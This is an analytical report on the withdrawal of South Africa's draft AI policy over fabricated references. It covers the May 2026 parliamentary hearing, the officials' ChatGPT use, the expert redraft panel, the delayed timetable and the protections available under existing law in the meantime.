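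The requirement to keep records is probably the most useful of these. Deloitte's team used AI on the citations at the end of the project and saw this as a publishing task. A bidder might not think to mention such use on a form months earlier. A record of the tool's inputs and outputs would at least let a reviewer find the affected citations.

Disclosure rules for officials have a similar difficulty. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes guidance that requires Australian finance department staff to disclose AI content that significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations. An official who asks a chatbot to tidy a bibliography may not think this requirement applies. The guidance also requires disclosure when people could mistake AI content for human work. This second requirement would cover more cases if staff applied it to references.

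The evidence that such rules work is weak, and some of these cases count against relying on them. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) took effect on 17 April 2025 and required staff and consultants to check AI output for accuracy and note its use. The province published Deloitte's health plan the following month. Much of the work may have predated the policy, but there was still time to check the citations before publication.

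Deloitte also had rules on AI use. Its Australian team had received training on the limits of generative AI and on checking output against source material, but it still issued a report with false sources. The firm also required staff to tell clients about AI use, but they had not done so. In both cases, the people responsible for the document could publish it without proving that anyone had followed the rules.

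A better test would count false references in a random sample of documents from before and after a rule took effect. Newfoundland could do this for consultants' work under its new right to audit suppliers, and Home Affairs' review could provide the "before" figures for South Africa if the department published them.

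## The parliamentary hearing of 26 May 2026

On 26 May, a month after the withdrawal, Malatsi and his officials appeared before the portfolio committee to explain how the false references had got into the draft. The ANC had demanded that he come at once, but he had asked to wait until the investigation was finished. The committee heard him before then, so some of its questions went unanswered. At least three times, Malatsi or Jordan-Dyani replied that the matter was part of the investigation.

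The committee met online. In a notice issued the day before, Parliament of South Africa (2026) described the subject as the "circumstances surrounding the withdrawal" and asked the department to account for the implications, the way forward and consequence management. The agenda in the Parliament of South Africa meeting list includes only those last three items, not the circumstances, so a presentation that kept to the agenda could omit the causes. The committee also had to hear a briefing on an unrelated electronic communications bill.

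### Malatsi's opening account

TechCabal's *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink* (2026) reports that Malatsi told MPs the department had not noticed any problem with the references before the press exposed them. McCrindle had already written to Malatsi, and News24 had questioned the department, before the story came out, though Malatsi's statement may be true of the department's own checks.

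Malatsi was unclear about the number of false references. TechAfrica News' *South Africa Hands AI Policy Over to Expert Panel After Draft Withdrawal* (2026) quotes him as saying "at least up to a maximum of six". News24 had reported at least six, and together with Article One had named seven different works. Malatsi doesn't seem to have told MPs which works the department had confirmed as false, so his figure doesn't settle the difference.

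He was firmer about the cause than in April, citing a "massive oversight" and undisclosed AI use in the policy, especially in its references. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reports the same admission and quotes Jordan-Dyani calling the incident "highly regrettable".

### The ChatGPT disclosure

Shaik Imraan Subrathie, the whip of the ANC's study group on communications, asked whether anyone had used AI at any stage of developing the policy and, if so, whether people had overseen it. His study group had taken it as given in its April statement that AI was used, but the question was still worth asking because the department had not yet explained how officials had used it.

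Malatsi replied that his ministry had seen no "red flags" about undeclared AI use in the substance of the draft. This is weak reassurance, because he also told MPs that the department had no system for detecting AI use that officials did not declare.

According to ITWeb, Jordan-Dyani said officials had indicated in internal discussions that ChatGPT was used to edit the document. Moonstone attributes the admission to the two suspended officials and adds that nobody had disclosed its use during drafting. Jordan-Dyani also said the department had found where the false references came from.

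She was repeating what officials had told her, and the investigation had not yet tested it. People under investigation have little reason to invent an admission like this, although they may have a reason to describe what they did as editing. In April, News24 had asked whether officials used AI for the text, the citations or both, and the department avoided the question. Her answer partly resolves it, since officials apparently did use AI on the text, at least for editing.

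"Editing" can mean anything from correcting commas to rewriting whole pages, so the word alone does not explain how references to nonexistent articles entered the list. A chatbot asked to correct the grammar of a finished chapter would not normally add sources, but it may well invent details if someone gives it an incomplete reference list and asks it to fill the gaps, as Deloitte's team did in Australia. The published accounts of the hearing do not record anyone telling MPs what the officials had asked ChatGPT to do.

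Whether AI edited the draft or wrote parts of it matters for judging the rest, but later accounts have blurred the distinction. An account by the IPU, the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, cites Diko and also refers to feedback that AI had written some sections of the policy, which is more than officials admitted on 26 May.

### The document from Chile

Jordan-Dyani treated the references separately from the editing. She said that officials had received a document from Chile, translated it from Spanish into English and used it as background for the draft. The false references came from that document, according to her remarks in Joburg ETC. She said "we're told" that the document was Chilean, so she may not have confirmed its origin.

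Chile is an unlikely source for these references. All seven suspect titles are about South Africa or Africa, and four of the works supposedly appeared in African journals. A document about AI in Chile would have little reason to cite a survey of South African AI law. The drafters could plausibly have had a Chilean document, since Mashologu told MPs in February that the 2024 framework was benchmarked against strategies from several countries, including Chile, according to ITWeb.

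Translation alone is therefore a poor explanation, and a person or a chatbot probably changed or added the references along the way. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- The Chilean document contained false references about Chile, and someone replaced them with South African versions.
- A drafter asked a chatbot to translate the document and adapt it to South Africa, and the chatbot added sources that looked local.
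- The references came from a separate chatbot answer and had nothing to do with Chile.

The second possibility fits Jordan-Dyani's account better than the third. Unlike the first, it doesn't require the Chilean document to have contained false references. But no evidence made public at the hearing rules out any of them.

Diko sought to clarify whether the suspended officials had translated a Chilean document whose fictitious references then ended up in the national policy. Jordan-Dyani had offered most of that explanation herself, but she replied that it was part of the ongoing investigation, so MPs could not tell whether it was a finding or a theory.

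The Spanish original, the English translation and the officials' ChatGPT history would probably settle the matter. Even without knowing Spanish, anyone could compare the reference lists in the original and the translation with the draft's. Section 56 of the Constitution allows a parliamentary committee to summon witnesses and documents, but in the published accounts no MP asks for these records.

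### The missing checks

Adil Nchabeleng, an MP for the MK Party, said there was nothing wrong in principle with using AI and asked what guidelines the department had. His party had been more critical in April.

Malatsi answered that it was critical for officials to disclose their use of AI and for the department to have its own checks for cases in which they did not, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". He said the department had fallen short on the checks. According to Moonstone, he described the failure as "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

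He also spoke more directly about his own part than in some of his April interviews. He told Subrathie that nobody had verified each reference, and that this was where "the oversight from my end comes in". He did not repeat his complaint that he had been misled, at least in the published accounts.

It is less clear what guidelines the department had. Mzekandaba describes its internal policy on responsible AI use as already in force, but Moonstone describes it as a framework that the department had begun developing. Both could be true if the department was applying a first version while working on a fuller one.

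Jordan-Dyani added that the department was working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance for other parts of the state. The withdrawn policy was meant to provide the overall framework for such guidance, so its drafters had been using AI before that framework existed.

### The committee's other objections

ITWeb reports several more complaints from MPs, without naming the members or their parties. One was that the presentation was too brief and dealt with remedies instead of what had gone wrong. The ChatGPT disclosure and the Chilean document both seem to have come out only when MPs asked questions, which supports this complaint. In the department's defence, the agenda was mainly about what would happen next.

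MPs also worried that the two suspended officials would become scapegoats for a failure of oversight. Jordan-Dyani replied that the department wanted accountability, not a "punitive process", which is an odd way to describe disciplinary proceedings that can end in dismissal. Malatsi gave a better answer when he admitted that systems had failed as well as people. But in the published accounts, neither of them said whether the investigation covered the managers who had approved the draft.

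The remaining objections concerned the panel of outside experts Malatsi had appointed to advise on the redraft. MPs wanted to know who would pay for it. According to The Citizen, Malatsi said the members would work for free and the department would cover only logistics, such as transport and perhaps a venue, but he gave no estimate of the cost.

Malatsi answered less fully when MPs asked what criteria he had used to select the panel's members. He mostly described the resulting panel, saying that it balanced academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity and that its members were globally recognised. The department added that they had declared any conflicts of interest. MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources* (2026) later reported that the panel's chair, Benjamin Rosman, said the minister had handpicked the group. A minister can reasonably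 choose his own advisers, but Malatsi could have told the committee plainly that he had done so.

Some MPs would have preferred a colloquium with many interested groups to a small panel. Malatsi replied that the panel was a "manageable team" and would not stop the department from consulting others. Jeanette Morwane, the acting deputy director-general who presented the plan for the redraft, said wider consultation would take place outside the panel's work, before the new draft came out for comment. Using both a panel and a colloquium makes sense, because a few specialists can check evidence more easily and a colloquium can hear from people the policy would affect. But the month-by-month timetable in The Citizen has no separate slot for wider consultation before the draft is published.

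MPs also asked why the department needed outsiders when it had experts of its own. When the discussion turned to whether the government had the ability to lead AI policy, Malatsi said, "The truth of the matter is we don't," according to Moonstone. He hoped officials would learn from the panel while working with it.

That admission also raises a problem for the draft's plan to have the department lead AI policy and oversee compliance. If the department lacked the expertise to write the policy, it would also have struggled to judge whether others were following it. Learning from unpaid advisers for a few months might help with the redraft, but it would hardly prepare the department for such a large, permanent job.

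### What the committee received afterwards

The ANC's study group got the appearance it had demanded in April, but it did not get the names of the officials responsible for drafting and checking the policy. Apparently, no outcome of the investigation had been published by early December.

Parliament's agenda for a committee meeting in June included adopting the minutes of the hearing and discussing quarterly performance reports from the department and other public bodies.

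Malatsi probably said that an internal drafting team would ensure that the department kept a prominent role in finalising the policy, as Mzekandaba quotes him. The Citizen reported that Parliament would keep "a prominent role", which could be read as promising MPs a larger part in the redraft. That version is probably a mistake, because the sentence was about the department's own staff.

In November the committee sought an update on the redraft, but the officials rewriting the policy said they had no mandate to brief it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) and Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026). Officials normally need permission from their superiors to discuss an unfinished policy, so they may have had no choice. Even so, the committee learned less about the redraft than it had in May,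 when Morwane at least presented a plan.

The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. An Act would give MPs more control than they have over the policy, because Parliament must pass it, whereas the Cabinet can adopt a policy by itself.

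## The expert panel and the delayed redraft, May to December 2026

Malatsi had announced the expert panel in his budget speech of 12 May, two weeks before the hearing. The published speech, *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2026/27*, names Benjamin Rosman as chair and lists six other members. Reuters also put the total at seven. ITWeb reported that MPs had asked about a panel of six, which is correct only if the chair is excluded.

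Malatsi chose the panel members quickly. CSIR, which employs one of them, says that member's appointment took effect on 1 May, five days after Malatsi withdrew the draft.

| Member | Position | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | Professor at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) and head of its MIND institute | AI research |
| Vukosi Marivate | Professor at the University of Pretoria | AI and data science |
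| Alison Gillwald | Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town | Digital policy |
| Heather Irvine | Partner at the law firm Bowmans | Competition and technology law |
| Tshepo Feela | Commissioner at the National Planning Commission | Planning and governance |
| Jabu Mtsweni | Senior manager at the CSIR | Cybersecurity and data governance |
| Lufuno Tshikalange | Advocate at Tshikosi Attorneys | Data privacy and cyber law |

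The panel is strong on computer science and law, but none of these posts is in healthcare, schooling or agriculture, the draft's three priority sectors. Malisa-van der Walt, a researcher at Stellenbosch University, argued in August that "a closed circle of seven experts" could not replace open discussion, however competent its members were. She also wanted philosophers and psychologists to take part.

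Several members have ties to organisations the policy could affect. According to MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa* (2026), Rosman's institute received R17.5 million in research grants from Google in 2025. Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, a South African AI company in which Rosman has also been involved. Irvine's firm advises businesses on AI regulation, and the CSIR would have had a seat on the regulators' forum proposed in the April draft.

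The members' ties make their conflict-of-interest declarations worth reading, but the department doesn't seem to have published them. The ties don't suggest that anyone has acted improperly, and South Africa has few AI experts without them.

The panel's members are unpaid. This saves little for a department that, by the figures in Malatsi's speech, keeps about R800 million of its budget after passing the rest to public bodies. It makes the members harder to accuse of tailoring their advice for money, but they have to fit work on an 86-page policy around their other work.

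### Five tasks and no vote

In Mzekandaba's account of the May briefing, the department limits the panel to five tasks:

1. Assess whether the withdrawn draft's positions are sound, whether the evidence for them is adequate, and whether they fit international practice and a "framing document" from the department.
2. Identify sections that the department should revise, expand or remove, and give reasons.
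3. Recommend verified, published sources to replace the fictitious ones and strengthen the evidence.
4. Answer specific questions from the minister in writing.
5. Review the new draft and an accompanying discussion document, then give a final opinion on whether they reflect the panel's recommendations and whether any serious concerns remain.

The panel advises the department, which writes the policy. Jeanette Morwane told MPs that the minister would take the panel's recommendations and that an internal team would redraft the policy. Rosman told MyBroadband in June that "we are not writing the policy". He added that the terms of reference don't oblige the department to follow all of the panel's advice.

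That is the right arrangement in principle, because ministers, unlike outside experts, answer to Parliament. It works much better if the public can see where the department rejected the advice. The fifth task would produce that information, but it is unclear from the published description of the mandate whether anyone outside government will see the final opinion.

The framing document could also narrow the review. The department uses it to set out the government's priorities, the legal principles and the direction of the policy. If it commits the government to an AI Ethics Board, for instance, the panel can improve the board's design but has less room to argue that existing regulators could do the board's work.

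The third task starts from the reference list, but it would be better to start from the policy's proposals, ask what research exists on each one, and drop a proposal if the research is against it. The instruction to strengthen the evidence leaves room for this. The April draft didn't rely on the suspect works for any particular claim, so they don't need replacing one by one. An expert who looked for real articles to fill the gaps in the list would be choosing evidence after the conclusions had been reached.

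The Citizen quotes Malatsi as saying that the panel would "authenticate all references". The panel's five tasks cover replacing the old sources and judging whether the new draft reflects the advice, but none of them explicitly requires the panel to check references that officials add during the redraft. Members could still raise a bad reference as a serious concern if they noticed it.

They would also have to check the version that is actually published. Under the May plan, the panel's last review came in October, before the draft went through the Cabinet process, so any later edits would get no outside check. Since the department has never published when the fabricated references entered the first draft, it would be sensible to check the reference list again on the day the draft goes to the Government Gazette.

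In early June Rosman was still unsure how much influence the panel would have. He planned to look for core principles that could guide its advice and help settle members' disagreements, so that the advice would not be "just a snapshot of what the technology looks like today". Lasting advice matters because, under the April draft, the government would review the policy only every three years.

### The change of approach in July

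On 29 July, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* that the government would provide guidelines and leave sectors to write their own AI strategies.

This would be a large change only if the department also removed most of the national proposals, such as the new bodies and the Superfund. The April draft had already left targets, responsible institutions and budgets to sector strategies.

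People who know a sector are more likely to write workable rules for it. But the departments of health, basic education and agriculture had no key role in the April draft. If they must now write strategies, someone has to give them the job, a deadline and staff who understand AI. National rules would still have to deal with harms that belong to no sector, such as a deepfake of a private person.

Phillip de Wet's main complaint was that the April draft avoided decisions. Leaving the choices to sectors would address this if the national guidelines set minimum requirements for every sector. Without those requirements, the government would be postponing the same decisions again, this time by leaving them to several departments.

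### How the timetable slipped

Under the plan that the department gave MPs in May, the panel would get to know the material in June, review it in July and consolidate its advice in August. Officials would draft until the end of September, the panel would do its final review in October, and the Cabinet would consider the result in November and December. Public comment would begin in January 2027.

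| Stated in | Draft reaches the Cabinet | Public comment begins | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | By November 2026 | January 2027 | By 31 March 2027 |
| September 2026 | By 31 March 2027 | After that | 2027/28 at the earliest (inferred) |
| October 2026 | By March 2027 | Only after Cabinet approval, not before March 2027 | 2027/28 at the earliest (inferred) |

The May plan was already too tight. To finish a 60-day comment period by 31 March, the department would have had to publish the draft by 30 January, which would have left no time to read the comments, change the text or return to the Cabinet. Publishing in the first days of January would have left about four weeks for those steps.

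The plan was apparently still in place in August, when Malisa-van der Walt listed its main dates. She wrote that the panel would present the revised version to the minister by September, which suggests a larger role in drafting it than Morwane had described. She added that a new consultation in January would only bring the country "back to where we left off in April".

By 21 September the date had moved. Schutters reported from the GovTech conference that Malatsi was committed to having the new draft before the Cabinet by the end of the financial year. The "by March" in the article's headline was therefore the deadline for ministers to receive it. The public would have to wait longer, and the policy would still be a draft.

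Before the withdrawal, Michalsons gave March 2027 as the date for the final policy, and in May Malatsi still promised a "policy outcome" by the end of March 2027. The date stayed the same, but the work due by then shrank from a finished policy to a draft for the Cabinet. Some press reports had blurred the difference between a draft and a finished policy from the start. In May MyBroadband's *Deadline to fix South Africa’s botched AI policy announced* (2026) called the version due in January the "next and final draft", although a consultation would follow it.

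At the end of October, van Rooyen (2026) confirmed in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the redraft was due to reach the Cabinet by March, months later than promised. The November deadline was presumably for the team to finish its own text, because the draft would then have to pass through the clusters of directors-general and Cabinet committees.

The known official explanation doesn't account for a slip of four months. In May Malatsi warned MPs that the timetable had "various dependencies", and named Cabinet procedure and the prescribed period for public comment, but the department knew about both when it chose November. The change of approach in July is a more likely cause, since officials may have had to restructure the text just when they were supposed to begin drafting. Seven busy volunteers may also have needed more than two months for their review.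 These last two explanations are guesses based on the order of events.

The delay is easier to defend than the original schedule. The department had failed to check 67 references after years of work, and it would have been strange to take less care with the second attempt just to meet a deadline. But companies and regulators must wait longer to learn what the government wants.

The length of the remaining delay depends on the Cabinet. In 2026 the department published its draft 16 days after the Cabinet first approved it. If the Cabinet decides on 31 March 2027 and the gap and comment period are as long as before, comments would close in mid-June 2027, a year after the deadline for the first consultation. A final policy would then be unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027.

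### The bibliography remark

At the conference in September, Malatsi also explained how the first draft had got through with fabricated references, saying "we didn't interrogate the bibliography". Whitehead based a headline on the remark four days later.

This matches what he admitted to Parliament in May. He also insisted that his side's feedback on the text had been robust, so he evidently sees the affair as a failure to check one part of an otherwise well-examined document.

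That account is believable, but robust feedback on the proposals should also have led his advisers to ask about evidence. They could have asked what research supported the Ethics Board or the job creation the draft promised without opening the bibliography.

The remark also suggests too small a remedy, because correcting the references would be enough only if the bibliography were the whole problem. The panel's mandate is rightly wider.

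### A redraft that nobody outside may read

In October an official said the redraft would not be published until the Cabinet had approved it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*).

The department followed the same order with the first draft, and there are good reasons for it. Ministers can argue more freely about an unpublished text, and companies won't start preparing for proposals that the Cabinet may delete. Publishing every version would also confuse people about which one to comment on.

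Only outsiders noticed the fabricated references in the April draft, however, and under the present plan they will again see the reference list only after the Cabinet has approved the document. If they find another invented source, the whole Cabinet will be embarrassed again.

The department could reduce this risk by publishing the reference list a few weeks before the policy and inviting people to check it. The list would reveal little about what the government has decided, and librarians, journalists and the cited authors would check it for free.

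Malisa-van der Walt went further, asking for regular progress reports that showed who was responsible for each stage, and for discussion on national television and community radio while officials were still drafting. She had taken part in a policy dialogue at the University of Johannesburg in July, so some discussion was taking place outside the panel. It is unclear how much of it reached the drafters.

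Parliament learned little more about the redraft than the public did. On 24 November, six days before the team's deadline, Whitehead and TechCentral reported that officials had not briefed the portfolio committee on it. The officials could have kept the text confidential and still told MPs whether the work was on schedule.

By early December the department had apparently not announced whether the team had met its deadline. In *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*, published on 1 December, Whitehead (2026) still treated the redraft as an opportunity and argued that the government should build rules into the policy instead of adding them later.

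### The department's rules for its own staff

Malatsi had promised an internal policy on AI use, and according to Jordan-Dyani, it had gone through the department's governance structures by the hearing on 26 May.

Moonstone gives the clearest description of what the rules should contain. Staff would have to disclose their use of AI, someone would have to validate the output, and whoever put it into an official document would be accountable for it. Jordan-Dyani also wanted stronger ways to verify work that involved AI, rather than relying on self-disclosure alone.

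The department doesn't seem to have published the text, so outsiders can't tell which tools officials may use, who carries out the validation or what happens to someone who breaks the rules. They also can't tell how the rules apply to borderline cases, such as asking a chatbot to tidy a finished reference list.

The second requirement matters most for the fabricated references. Suppose the rules had applied in 2025 and an official had used ChatGPT to edit the draft. A declaration would have told a colleague to look more carefully, but if the official had not declared it, the references would have been caught only if somebody checked them anyway. Requiring someone other than the drafter to open every cited source would be enough.

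People also need to understand why the rules exist. Rendani Mbuvha, a statistics professor at Wits quoted by The Citizen, said the blunder showed an urgent need to train policymakers in the promise and shortcomings of AI. The department's work with the National School of Government could help meet that need.

The rules contain no policy decisions for the Cabinet, so the department has little reason to keep them secret. If it published them, other departments could copy them, and readers of the next draft could judge whether the drafters had followed them. The department could also briefly state in that draft which AI tools officials used, what they used them for, and who verified the sources.

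### What applies in the meantime

South Africa has no AI Act. Michalsons explained to its clients that the April draft would have relied on existing laws, existing regulators and new oversight bodies. Without the policy, the existing laws and regulators remain in place, but the new oversight bodies do not exist.

Fasken (2026) therefore advised companies to set up their own rules for AI now rather than "wait and see". Other fields of law also apply. DLA Piper reminded employers that South African policy favours employees, so a company that introduces AI has to plan for possible job losses and retrain its staff.

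For many automated decisions about individuals, the most useful law is the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA). Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to score job applicants for reliability, and the software rejects a woman without anyone reading her application. Section 71 generally forbids a decision that seriously affects a person if it rests solely on an automated profile of them. The Act makes an exception for decisions connected with a contract, but in a case like hers the company would have to protect her interests by letting her argue against the decision and giving her enough information about the logic behind it to do so.

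She can complain to the Information Regulator, which can order the company to comply. If the company ignores the order, it risks a fine of up to R10 million.

The word "solely" limits the protection. If a manager glances at the software's list and approves it, the company can argue that a person made the decision. Section 71 itself also doesn't require the company to tell the applicant that software rejected her, so she may never find out that she has grounds to complain.

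POPIA offers no remedy when AI causes harm without using the victim's personal information. Suppose a maize farmer asks a chatbot how much herbicide to use, follows the wrong answer and loses his crop. No one has misused his data or made a decision about him. He could try consumer protection law or sue for negligence, but he would probably face a foreign developer whose terms of use warn that answers may be wrong. The AI Insurance Superfund might have paid him, but the department never settled who could claim from it.
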